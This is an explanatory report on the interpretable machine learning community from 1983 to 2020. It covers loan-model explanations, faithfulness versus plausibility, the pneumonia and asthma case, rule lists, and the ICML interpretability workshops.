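# The human-interpretable machine learning community and its standards for what counts as an explanation

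## What these researchers explain, and the terms they use

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how people can understand models that computers learn from data. Banks use such models to predict which borrowers will repay, hospitals to predict which patients are in danger, and courts to predict which prisoners will be arrested again after release. The people affected by a prediction and those who must act on it often want to know why the model made it.

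Around 2016, a community of researchers formed around that demand. Most came from machine learning, and others came from law and the study of how people use computers. They have never agreed on what interpretability is, and their standards for a good explanation have changed several times since.

### A model and its score

A trained model is a function f that takes a list of input values x, which researchers call features, and returns a prediction ŷ = f(x). A training procedure adjusts f until its predictions match the known outcomes of past cases about as well as the chosen form of model allows.

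In one lending example, a tutorial for AI Explainability 360, a free software toolkit from IBM, uses the records of 10,459 homeowners who applied for a line of credit. Each record holds 23 features and one outcome, namely whether the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. If a bank refuses everyone a model marks as a bad risk, the model becomes a loan-approval model.

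The simplest model in the tutorial uses only two of the features. One is a risk estimate, a number that consolidates several risk markers (higher is better). The other is the number of satisfactory credit accounts, meaning accounts that the applicant has paid on time. The output is a refusal if either of these rules holds:

- the risk estimate is 75 or lower, and the applicant has 17 or fewer satisfactory accounts;
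- the risk estimate is 72 or lower, and the applicant has more than 17 satisfactory accounts.

Everyone else gets approval. In effect, a longer record of paid accounts lowers the bar from 76 to 73.

Researchers score a model on held-out data, cases kept back from training, because a model can fit the cases it learned from and still fail on new ones. Accuracy is the share of held-out cases where f(x) equals the true outcome. The two rules reach 69.7%. Refusing everybody would reach about 52%, since 5,459 of the applicants were bad risks. The tutorial also trains a weighted sum of 36 terms, which reaches 72.6%, and a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, which reaches 72.2%. The network is tiny by current standards, but a reader still can't interpret its 262 trained numbers.

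These models differ even though their scores are similar. The table shows the results of applying the two rules to four people from the tutorial, alongside the network's predictions.

| Person | Risk estimate | Satisfactory accounts | Two rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1272 | 65 | 17 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Applicant 8 | 82 | 22 | Approve | Approve |
| Applicant 9 | 74 | 61 | Approve | Approve |
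| A past applicant | 73 | 19 | Approve | Refuse |

It is hard to tell from a model's accuracy how it reaches its output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that the usual metrics are calculated from only the predictions and the true answers. A model can therefore score well while reaching its predictions in a dangerous way. Lipton's example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that had kept them alive, and the prediction would have become false.

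### Four explanations of one refusal

Applicant 1272, who has 17 satisfactory accounts and a risk estimate of 65, was refused. Researchers have offered at least four kinds of explanation for a refusal like this.

The bank could give the applicant the rules. The applicant could then check that 65 is below 75 and that 17 accounts are not more than 17, and could work out what the decision would be for anyone else. This works because the model has only two rules, whereas the network's 262 numbers would not be a satisfying explanation.

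Another kind of explanation, which researchers call a feature attribution, gives each input a score for its part in the decision. A crude way to compute one is to replace one of applicant 1272's figures with an approved applicant's and see whether the decision changes. If the approved applicant is applicant 8, swapping in the risk estimate of 82 turns the refusal into an approval, while swapping in the 22 accounts changes nothing, so the risk estimate scores 1 and the number of accounts scores 0. If it is applicant 9, neither the risk estimate of 74 nor the 61 accounts reverses the decision alone, though the two together do, so both features score 0. The model and the refused applicant are the same in both calculations, so the apparent reason for the refusal depends on which approved applicant is used for comparison.

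Lenders in the United States have long faced a version of this problem, since they must tell rejected applicants why they were refused credit. The official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9* from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), accepts several methods for choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and to report the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

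A bank could also point to a similar past case, much as doctors cite case studies. For the neural network, the tutorial runs a program that searches the training data for refused applicants who resemble applicant 1272 and weights them by how well they represent the case. The closest match, with 78% of the weight, is the past applicant in the table. Under the two rules, that same person would have got the loan, so a precedent applies only to the model that produced it. Resemblance also doesn't show which shared feature mattered. The tutorial suggests that a bank employee would notice similar "delinquency behavior" in the two records and refuse the loan with more confidence. But neither record shows any missed payments, which lowers the predicted risk according to the tutorial's own list of variables, so delinquency is probably not why the network refused these two people.

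The remaining kind of explanation, the counterfactual, gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) set out its standard form, which says that the model returned this result because certain variables had these values, and that it would have returned a different result if they had those other values and everything else had stayed the same. For example, a lender refuses a person with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. Under the two rules, either a risk estimate of 76 or an estimate of 73 with one more satisfactory account would have reversed the decision for applicant 1272. Which change is smaller depends on how much a point of risk counts relative to an account. Wachter and colleagues thought that several counterfactuals would often help more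 than the nearest one alone, because the nearest may involve something the person cannot change.

The tutorial finds a different answer for the neural network. The risk estimate would have to rise from 65 to about 81, the average age of the accounts from 52 to about 66 months, and the number of satisfactory accounts from 17 to a little over 21. Because the search program tries only increases, its answers could not have included paying off debt, a decrease that many people would think of first.

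In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, the paper that introduced the IBM toolkit, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) argued that different people need different explanations. A loan officer checking a recommendation may want to see similar cases. The refused applicant wants to know what to change, and a bank executive wants to know whether the model behaves reasonably in general. Their argument seems right, but it is about which explanations people want and doesn't address whether those explanations are true of the model.

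### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

A transparent model is one whose own structure a person can read, like the two rules. Its opposite is a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wrote that a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. The two-rule model would be a black box to applicant 1272 if the bank refused to disclose it.

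A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training. The feature scores, the past case and the smallest change are all post-hoc, and they are as easy to produce for the network as for the rules. Lipton observed that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in this sense, because people may decide by one process and explain themselves by another. One common post-hoc method is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original model's predictions.

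Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as the refusal of applicant 1272, while a global explanation describes how the whole model behaves, as the two rules do. Generalising from a local explanation is risky. Applicant 1272 might tell a friend that the pass mark is 76, but a friend with 20 satisfactory accounts would need only 73.

Researchers use the terms "explainable" and "interpretable" inconsistently. Arya and colleagues wrote that they used the two "fairly interchangeably", and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, also treated them as synonyms. Rudin insisted on a strict division, in which an interpretable model provides its own explanation and "explainable" machine learning builds a second model to account for a black box. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI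 (XAI)*, still found no consistent definition of either word. In this report, interpretability means the degree to which a person can understand a model or its outputs, without specifying how to measure that understanding. Explainable AI, or XAI, means the wider research area that produces explanations of AI systems, although many authors reserve the name for post-hoc methods.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

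Suppose the bank writes to applicant 1272 that it refused the application because balances on credit cards and similar accounts were at 57% of their limits. The figure matches the applicant's record, and lenders do worry about debt, so the applicant would probably accept the explanation. But if the bank used the two-rule model, the explanation is false. Neither rule uses the debt figure, so the bank would have refused the application even if the figure had been zero. An applicant who believed the letter might spend a year paying off the cards and, with the same risk estimate and number of accounts, be refused again.

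Jacovi and Goldberg supplied the standard terms for this problem. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Older papers often use "fidelity" for faithfulness, and some use "persuasiveness" for plausibility. The letter about debt is plausible but unfaithful. It would describe the tutorial's 36-term model more accurately, because that model gives the same debt figure one of its three largest weights. Nobody can therefore judge an explanation's faithfulness from its wording without knowing which model it describes.

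Conversely, a faithful explanation can sound arbitrary. Under the two rules, an applicant with a risk estimate of 74 and 17 accounts is refused, but would have been approved with one more account. American lending rules require the faithful explanation. According to the CFPB's commentary, the stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even where the applicant may not see the connection with creditworthiness, as with the age of the applicant's car. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied this to complex algorithms. If a model led to a refusal because of somebody's profession, a lender who wrote "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. But the National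 Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) noted that the withdrawal changed no statute, regulation or official interpretation, so lenders must still give accurate reasons.

European law has moved in a similar direction. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the EU's data protection regulation contained no legally binding right to explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned away after an automated credit check. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such a person is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made that enables them to understand and challenge it. A plausible but inaccurate explanation would be a poor basis for a challenge, because the customer would be contesting a reason that the system never used.

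Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. An obviously bad explanation would at least put the judge on guard. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) called the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, because an explanation can convince people regardless of whether the model is correct or the explanation is faithful.

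Asking people which explanations they find good therefore cannot show whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Showing that an explanation helps people in their work is not enough either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as its reasons, choosing random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with meaningful words and would make better decisions, though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The example is artificial, but any link between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect.

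Even a surrogate that reproduces a model's predictions may misrepresent how the model makes them. Rudin again uses the example of models that predict new arrests. Most of these models use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race, but both features correlate with race in the available data. A surrogate could therefore use race to predict the model's output fairly accurately, and someone reading the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the model labels people as risks because they are black.

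Faithfulness is still difficult to assess in practice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, and observes that because nobody can directly watch a language model's decision-making process, researchers have to assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. The two-rule loan model needs no proxy, because anyone who doubts the letter about debt can read both rules and see that neither includes debt.

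## Models that people could read, 1983–2015

The first researchers who wanted machine-learned models to be understandable worked on programs that induce rules from examples. They wanted small models that an expert could read, and they expected people to use the rules. In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, Michalski (1983) made this expectation a principle, the comprehensibility postulate, which says that what a program induces from data should resemble the description a human expert would give. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) reports that Michalski considered the postulate "crucial", but that later researchers rarely did more about it than prefer simple models.

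Expert systems, which apply if–then rules collected from human specialists, already explained themselves in roughly this way. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. When it requested a test result, the doctor could type WHY, and the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. The British AI researcher Donald Michie thought that displaying the sequence of rules behind an expert system's action explained it "somewhat trivially but quite effectively".

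These explanations were faithful, because the program displayed the rules it had actually run, but they could leave out something the reader needed. In 1983 William Clancey, who was trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, discussed a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule left out the reason, which is that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth, so a student could learn the rule without knowing when a doctor might reasonably break it.

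In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. The strong criterion also requires the program to express what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. The ultra-strong criterion requires the program to teach its result to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied the same data alone. The two-rule loan model meets the strong criterion. To show that it meets the ultra-strong one, somebody would have to give the rules to one group of loan officers and the 10,459 records to another, and compare how well the two groups predict who will repay.

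No one documented such a test for almost thirty years. Accuracy was easier to measure than comprehensibility, so by the 1990s definitions of machine learning tended to mention only accuracy.

### Copying a neural network into a tree

Neural networks were often more accurate than learned rules, but they had no rules for people to read. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) tried to combine the accuracy of networks with the readability of rules. Their program, TREPAN, trains a decision tree to imitate a network. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction.

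TREPAN first replaces the true outcomes in the training data with the network's predictions, then builds the tree one question at a time. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data because every question splits the remaining examples into smaller groups. TREPAN therefore generates more examples. It draws a random value for each feature, based on how common the values are in the training data and limited to those that fit the answers leading to that point in the tree. It then labels the new example with the network's prediction. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 examples, real and generated, to choose each question.

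To decide where the next question should go, TREPAN scores every open point n in the tree:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at point n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. If 20% of cases reach a point and the tree agrees with the network on 70% of them, the point scores 0.06. If 5% reach another point and the tree agrees on half of them, that point scores 0.025, so the algorithm adds the next question at the first point. The experiments limited the tree to 15 questions.

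Craven and Shavlik scored the finished tree on accuracy and on fidelity, which they defined as the percentage of held-out cases where the tree and the network give the same answer. They compared it with a tree learned directly from the data by C4.5, a standard program.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
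| Promoters (DNA regions that start gene activity) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On every task, the tree that imitated the network was more accurate than the tree that C4.5 learned from the real outcomes, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. The trees were less successful as explanations. On promoters, the tree's prediction differed from the network's in about one case in seven, so the tree explained a prediction that the network did not make. Even when the predictions match, they may depend on different factors, as in Rudin's example of a surrogate that uses race. In 2016, LIME applied the same idea of imitation to one prediction at a time.

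Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and used tree size as a proxy. They counted size in two ways, by questions and by conditions, which sometimes gave opposite results. A TREPAN question such as "do at least two of these three conditions hold?" counts as one question but three conditions. On the promoters dataset, TREPAN's trees averaged fewer questions than C4.5's (9.2 against 11.2) but about twice as many conditions (23.8 against 11.2). Craven and Shavlik concluded that the extracted trees were as comprehensible as conventional ones, but they reported no test with readers.

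### Breiman's case for accuracy

The statistician Leo Breiman had helped develop one of the main methods for learning decision trees, which are readable models, but he thought researchers who insisted on readability were giving up too much predictive accuracy. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he wrote that most statisticians assumed a simple model of how nature produced their data and then interpreted its parameters. A smaller group, which he joined, treated nature's mechanism as unknown and looked for the function that predicted best.

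Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, his own method of combining the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He preferred the forests, writing that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." If a simple model predicts badly, he argued, its readable parameters describe the model and may be wrong about nature.

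He also observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Two researchers who read equally accurate models may therefore get clear but different accounts of what matters. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a model to learn about the world. It matters less to a doctor who wants to know how a particular model will affect patients, since the doctor needs a correct account of the model even if the model is wrong about nature.

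### The first experiments with readers

Some people who liked rule-based models also criticized the assumption that smaller models are easier to understand. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Michael Pazzani's complaint from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only factor that matters.

One of the earliest large experiments was on topic models, programs that sort the vocabulary of a collection of documents into topics. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each document is a mixture of topics. Researchers usually printed a few topics to show that they made sense, but chose between models by how well each model predicted the words in unseen documents. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the models that predicted better also produced more sensible topics.

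"Reading Tea Leaves" (2009) tested three types of topic model, trained on 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics per model. In the main task, word intrusion, participants saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another, and had to pick the intruder. In a list such as dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, nearly everyone picks apple. If a topic has no clear theme, people have to guess. A topic's score was the share of participants who found the intruder. Eight paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each item.

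A second task tested whether the model's topics suited the documents. Participants saw an article's title and opening with four topics, three that the model had weighted heavily for that article and one that it had not, and picked the topic they thought did not belong.

The correlated topic model, the most elaborate of the three, was generally the best predictor. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, it ranked the words that occurred in an unseen article 852nd on average in a vocabulary of 15,273, compared with 930th and 945th for the other models. But its topics did worst with the participants. Across the models, word intrusion scores tended to fall as prediction improved. One topic consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight participants chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had included it in the topic.

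The experiment showed that researchers could not take a good prediction score as evidence of sensible topics, as many had done until then. It did not show that better prediction generally makes a model harder to understand, because it compared only nine models for each collection. Chang and colleagues also suggested that the correlated topic model may have done poorly because its topics overlap, so an intruder could come from a closely related topic and be hard to spot.

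In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested formats that rule researchers had always considered readable. They asked people to solve problems with decision trees, rules or decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid with the decision for each, and measured their accuracy, speed and confidence. Tables did significantly better on all three measures, and participants also voted them the easiest to use. Since tables, trees and rules can express the same decisions, a model's layout matters as well as its size. However, the participants were inexperienced, while Michalski's postulate concerned experts.

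A later experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues compared short rules with long ones. The researchers showed people pairs of rules that covered about the same number of cases, on subjects such as poisonous mushrooms and the quality of life in cities, and asked which rule was more plausible. The 390 participants gave nearly 3,000 judgments. They showed no general preference for the shorter rule, and on two of the four subjects they leaned towards the longer one. These judgments are evidence about what convinces people, but a long rule may sound better supported and still be harder to apply without mistakes.

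### The pneumonia model

The strongest argument for readable models came from medicine. Lipton's example of the asthma patients comes from a mid-1990s project. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisited that project with a new kind of model.

The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of patients, a neural network scored 0.86, well above the 0.77 of logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The team nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients.

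They did so because another program in the project, which learned rules, had found the pattern Lipton described, in which asthma seemed to lower the risk of death. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

The team knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients. But they worried that the network might contain similar patterns that the rule learner had missed, and they could not check because nobody could read the network. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

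The model of 2015 was an attempt to remove the choice between accuracy and safety. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where E[y] is the predicted probability p of death, and g converts it into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the number of points to add or subtract for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, such as age and cancer together. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line. Here the training procedure shapes the curves from the data, then ranks all possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors and keeps the most useful ones. The pneumonia model had 46 features and so 1,035 possible pairs, of which it kept ten.

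A doctor can read a patient's points off the 56 resulting graphs and add them up. The average risk of about 10% corresponds to a score of −2.2. One extra point raises the score to −1.2, or a risk of about 23%. Being under 50 subtracts 0.27 points, and being 86 adds 0.35.

The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. They also used the method to predict which of about 100,000 hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days.

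| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many small trees added together) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On both problems the additive model with pairs did as well as the black boxes or slightly better. The table omits the 1990s neural network, which Caruana and colleagues put about 0.02 above logistic regression on these patients. That would make it roughly level with the new model. Some of the gain over logistic regression came from the learned curves. Medical experts had divided features such as age into ranges for the original project, and when the researchers trained the new model on those ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

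Like the rule learner, the new model gave asthma a negative score. A doctor who sees the graph can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma adds points. Deletion is simple because the model centres every graph on zero across the training patients, so removing one doesn't shift the overall risk. Retraining without the asthma feature would be less safe, since the graphs of related features would change and could pick up some of the same effect.

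The graphs also showed patterns that the earlier team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had a gap between 40 and 120 because the data contained no rates in that range. Someone had apparently entered all of them as zero, meaning normal.

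The case shows that reading a model can reveal a danger that its score on held-out patients does not. It is also a counterexample to the claim that readable models always predict worse. The evidence for other lessons people draw from it is weaker.

Nobody showed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern. The 2015 paper says that it "certainly" had, since the rule learner had found the pattern in the data, while Caruana (2017) wrote "probably" in lecture slides. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the same work, says the researchers "believe" the network also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The inference is plausible, and the team could have checked it without reading the network, by switching the asthma entry for some patients and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. The readable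 model's advantage is that it shows doctors every feature, including those nobody would have thought to check.

The doctor still has to recognise a bad pattern. Asthma stood out because physicians know that it is dangerous for people with pneumonia. A harmful pattern that fitted medical expectations would probably go unnoticed, and the paper did not measure how many such patterns doctors catch. Checking a model also gets harder as the number of graphs grows. The model for returning patients had more than 4,000 terms, so for each of three patients the researchers showed only the six terms that added most to the risk. Those terms accurately explain much of each patient's prediction, but showing them does not let doctors search the whole model for other harmful patterns.

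Doctors can't estimate the corrected score from the data either. To measure the risk of asthmatic patients who don't get intensive care, a hospital would have to withhold it from some of them. Doctors must therefore set the score by judgment. Testing the model on held-out patients can't show whether the doctors chose well, because the asthmatic patients in that group also received intensive care. An edit that makes the model safer could even lower its AUC on those patients.

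Caruana (2022) called the original model a good one for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen to patients under the care they receive, and said that it needed repair only before anyone used it to decide on treatment. The graphs show what the model computes, and Caruana and colleagues warned readers against taking them as answers to causal questions, such as whether asthma protects people.

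### Rule lists and typical cases

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cynthia Rudin's group tried to show that rules could also compete with black boxes. Rudin would later argue that nobody should use an explained black box for high-stakes decisions if a readable model will do. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, used the format of the old expert systems, but had the program learn the rules from data. One of their lists predicts the risk of a stroke within a year for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat:

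- if the patient has paralysis of one side of the body and is over 60, 58.9%;
- otherwise, if there is a cerebrovascular disorder, which indicates an earlier stroke, 47.8%;
- otherwise, if there has been a "mini-stroke", 23.8%;
- otherwise, if a carotid artery is narrowed or blocked without tissue death, 15.8%;
- otherwise, if the patient has had an altered state of consciousness and is over 60, 16.0%;
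- otherwise, if the patient is 70 or younger, 4.6%;
- otherwise, 8.7%.

To build such a list, the program first collects every condition, or pair of conditions, that applies to at least 10% of patients. This gave about 2,200 candidates. It then searches for good lists by repeatedly adding, removing or moving a candidate at random. The probability of a list d given the data is proportional to the product of two quantities:

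p(d | data) ∝ p(outcomes | d) × p(d)

The first is high when the list separates patients who had strokes from those who did not. The second, which the researchers set in advance, is higher for lists of about three rules with about one condition each. A longer list therefore has to fit the data better to make up for its length. Once the list is fixed, the risk for each rule is (s + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of patients the rule catches and s is the number of those who had a stroke.

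The researchers used records of 12,586 patients, with 4,148 features. Their lists reached an average AUC of 0.756, compared with 0.774 for a random forest and 0.721 for CHADS₂, a score that doctors already used and can work out by hand from five factors. Averaging over all the lists the program had sampled matched the forest, at 0.775, but Letham and colleagues acknowledged that the average was no longer interpretable. Unlike in the pneumonia study, the readable model was slightly less accurate.

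They described their model as just as interpretable as CHADS₂, on the evidence that it had a similar number of parts, the proxy Craven and Shavlik had used. A short list can still be misread. In their example about Titanic passengers, the first rule covers adult men and the second gives third-class passengers a 44% chance of survival. Someone who reads only the second rule might think that 44% of all third-class passengers survived, but the figure covers only the women and children.

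In *The Bayesian Case Model*, Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) wrote that sparsity, meaning a small number of features, is often a poor or incomplete measure of interpretability, and they tested their own model on people. Been Kim, then a student, later organised workshops on interpretability at a leading machine learning conference, starting in 2016.

Their model sorts data into groups and explains each group through a typical real member, called the prototype, and the few features that define the group. In a collection of recipes, for example, it found a chili group whose prototype was a "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose defining ingredients were beer, chili powder and tomato. The model assumes that members of a group tend to share the prototype's values for the defining features and may take any value for the rest. The researchers gave the prototype's value for a defining feature a starting weight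 of 51 and each other possible value a starting weight of 1.

In the test, 24 people each saw the ingredients of 16 recipes and assigned each recipe to one of four to six groups. The groups were shown as prototypes for half of the recipes, and for the other half as lists of top ingredients from latent Dirichlet allocation, one of the topic models in Chang's experiment. These lists were as long as the prototypes' ingredient lists, so length could not explain a difference in results. People chose the right group 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with the topic model, and took about 32 seconds per question with either.

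The experiment supports only part of the method. It did not test the defining features, because participants saw the prototype's ingredients without any sign of which ones defined the group. Sorting recipes is also easy for people who cook, and a prototype may help less when its details are unfamiliar. When asked afterwards, participants expressed no significant preference for either kind of explanation, and Kim and colleagues inferred that people had not noticed how much better they did with the prototypes.

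## How a research community formed, 2016–2020

Been Kim organised the first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning with Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney of IBM. It took place in New York on 23 June 2016 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual conferences. Until then, people who built readable models and people who explained black-box models had no regular meeting of their own at ICML.

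The organisers were optimistic. According to ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), researchers were starting to build interpretable models on a large scale, using the same advances in optimisation and statistical inference that had made black boxes such as deep neural networks possible. Letham's rule lists are an example of these interpretable models.

The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) list five invited speakers, not all of whom were primarily machine-learning researchers. Susan Athey is an economist, Jacob Feldman is a psychologist who studies how people learn categories, and Hanna Wallach applies machine learning to social science. The other two were Rich Caruana, who was presumably already well known to this audience, and Percy Liang, who works on language and machine learning.

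Most of the 24 papers offered methods, some of which produced readable models. Su, Wei, Varshney and Malioutov, for example, learned rules made of "and" and "or" conditions, with a penalty for each extra feature. Others explained models that were already trained. Hara and Hayashi replaced a large collection of decision trees with a much smaller set of rules that made similar predictions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argued for methods that could explain any model without access to its inner workings. Krause, Perer and Bertini used interactive graphics to let people explore how a model's predictions change with its inputs. Goodman and Flaxman wrote about European law, and Lipton criticised the area for having no agreed definition of its subject.

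Researchers in this group mostly considered a model interpretable if it had few rules or features, much as Craven and Shavlik had considered small decision trees interpretable twenty years before. Lipton objected that many papers declared their models interpretable "axiomatically", with no further argument.

### From New York to the fifth meeting

The second workshop, ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, held in Sydney on 10 August 2017, had a more explicit purpose. It said that doctors, judges and business executives increasingly relied on predictions from models they could not understand, and called for interpretable, highly accurate models that these people could trust and use safely. Its list of topics now began with "quantifying and axiomatizing interpretability", followed by the psychology of how people learn concepts.

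The programme did not match the list very closely. Of the nine papers in *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (eds. Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017), one proposed a formal framework for interpretability and none was mainly about psychology. The panellists were Tony Jebara, Bernhard Schölkopf, Kim and Varshney, all machine-learning researchers (ICML, *Panel Discussion*, 2017).

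By the third workshop, in Stockholm on 14 July 2018, some researchers had begun to test the explanations themselves. Kim, Varshney and Weller (2018) collected 17 papers in *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, including a benchmark for methods that explain neural networks and a study of whether such methods are robust. The collection also includes a paper on the question "interpretable to whom?" and another on whether telling people a model's accuracy affects their trust in it. Judging by the titles, about ten of the papers were about explaining trained models, and only two proposed new readable models, one based on decision trees and the other on rules.

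The organisers merged their meeting with a workshop on interactive data analysis to form ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019). The joint event was for people who wanted humans to take part in machine learning by labelling data, correcting models or reading explanations. Interpretability had an hour of short talks and a discussion of Senate Bill 10, a Californian law, rejected by voters in 2020, that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments of defendants.

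The workshop used its own name again for its fifth meeting, on 17 July 2020. ICML's announcement described interpretability as a bridge to other parts of AI, such as reasoning and planning. It also repeated, almost word for word, the 2016 announcement's statement that this was "a very exciting time" because of advances in optimisation and inference. Neither announcement gave a criterion for a good explanation.

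The series was part of a much wider expansion. *Machine Learning Interpretability*, a 2019 paper by Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso, listed 14 events or series of events on the subject. Only one, on fairness and accountability, had started before 2016.

One of the new events, a workshop on interpretable machine learning for complex systems, had a different aim from Kim's series, although she helped to organise it. It was held in Barcelona in December 2016 as part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), another of the field's main conferences. The organisers hoped that researchers could learn about the world from the structure of an accurate model. Their example, in the NIPS (2016) workshop book, was a model that predicts crime. If people could see what the model had learned, they might understand what drives crime and design better policies.

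Meeting this standard is harder than describing the model accurately. Police records contain only the crimes that someone reported or the police discovered, so a model may learn where officers patrol as well as where people commit crimes. A faithful explanation of that model could still mislead a policymaker, as Caruana's asthma graph could mislead a doctor.

At the same workshop, Finale Doshi-Velez, who was working with Kim on how to evaluate interpretability, said that asking for interpretability was as vague as asking for "good predictions". Researchers who want good predictions have to choose a measure, such as average accuracy or the share of sick patients a model detects. She thought people who wanted interpretability should also say what they needed it for and choose a test that fits that purpose.

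### Does machine learning need interpretability?

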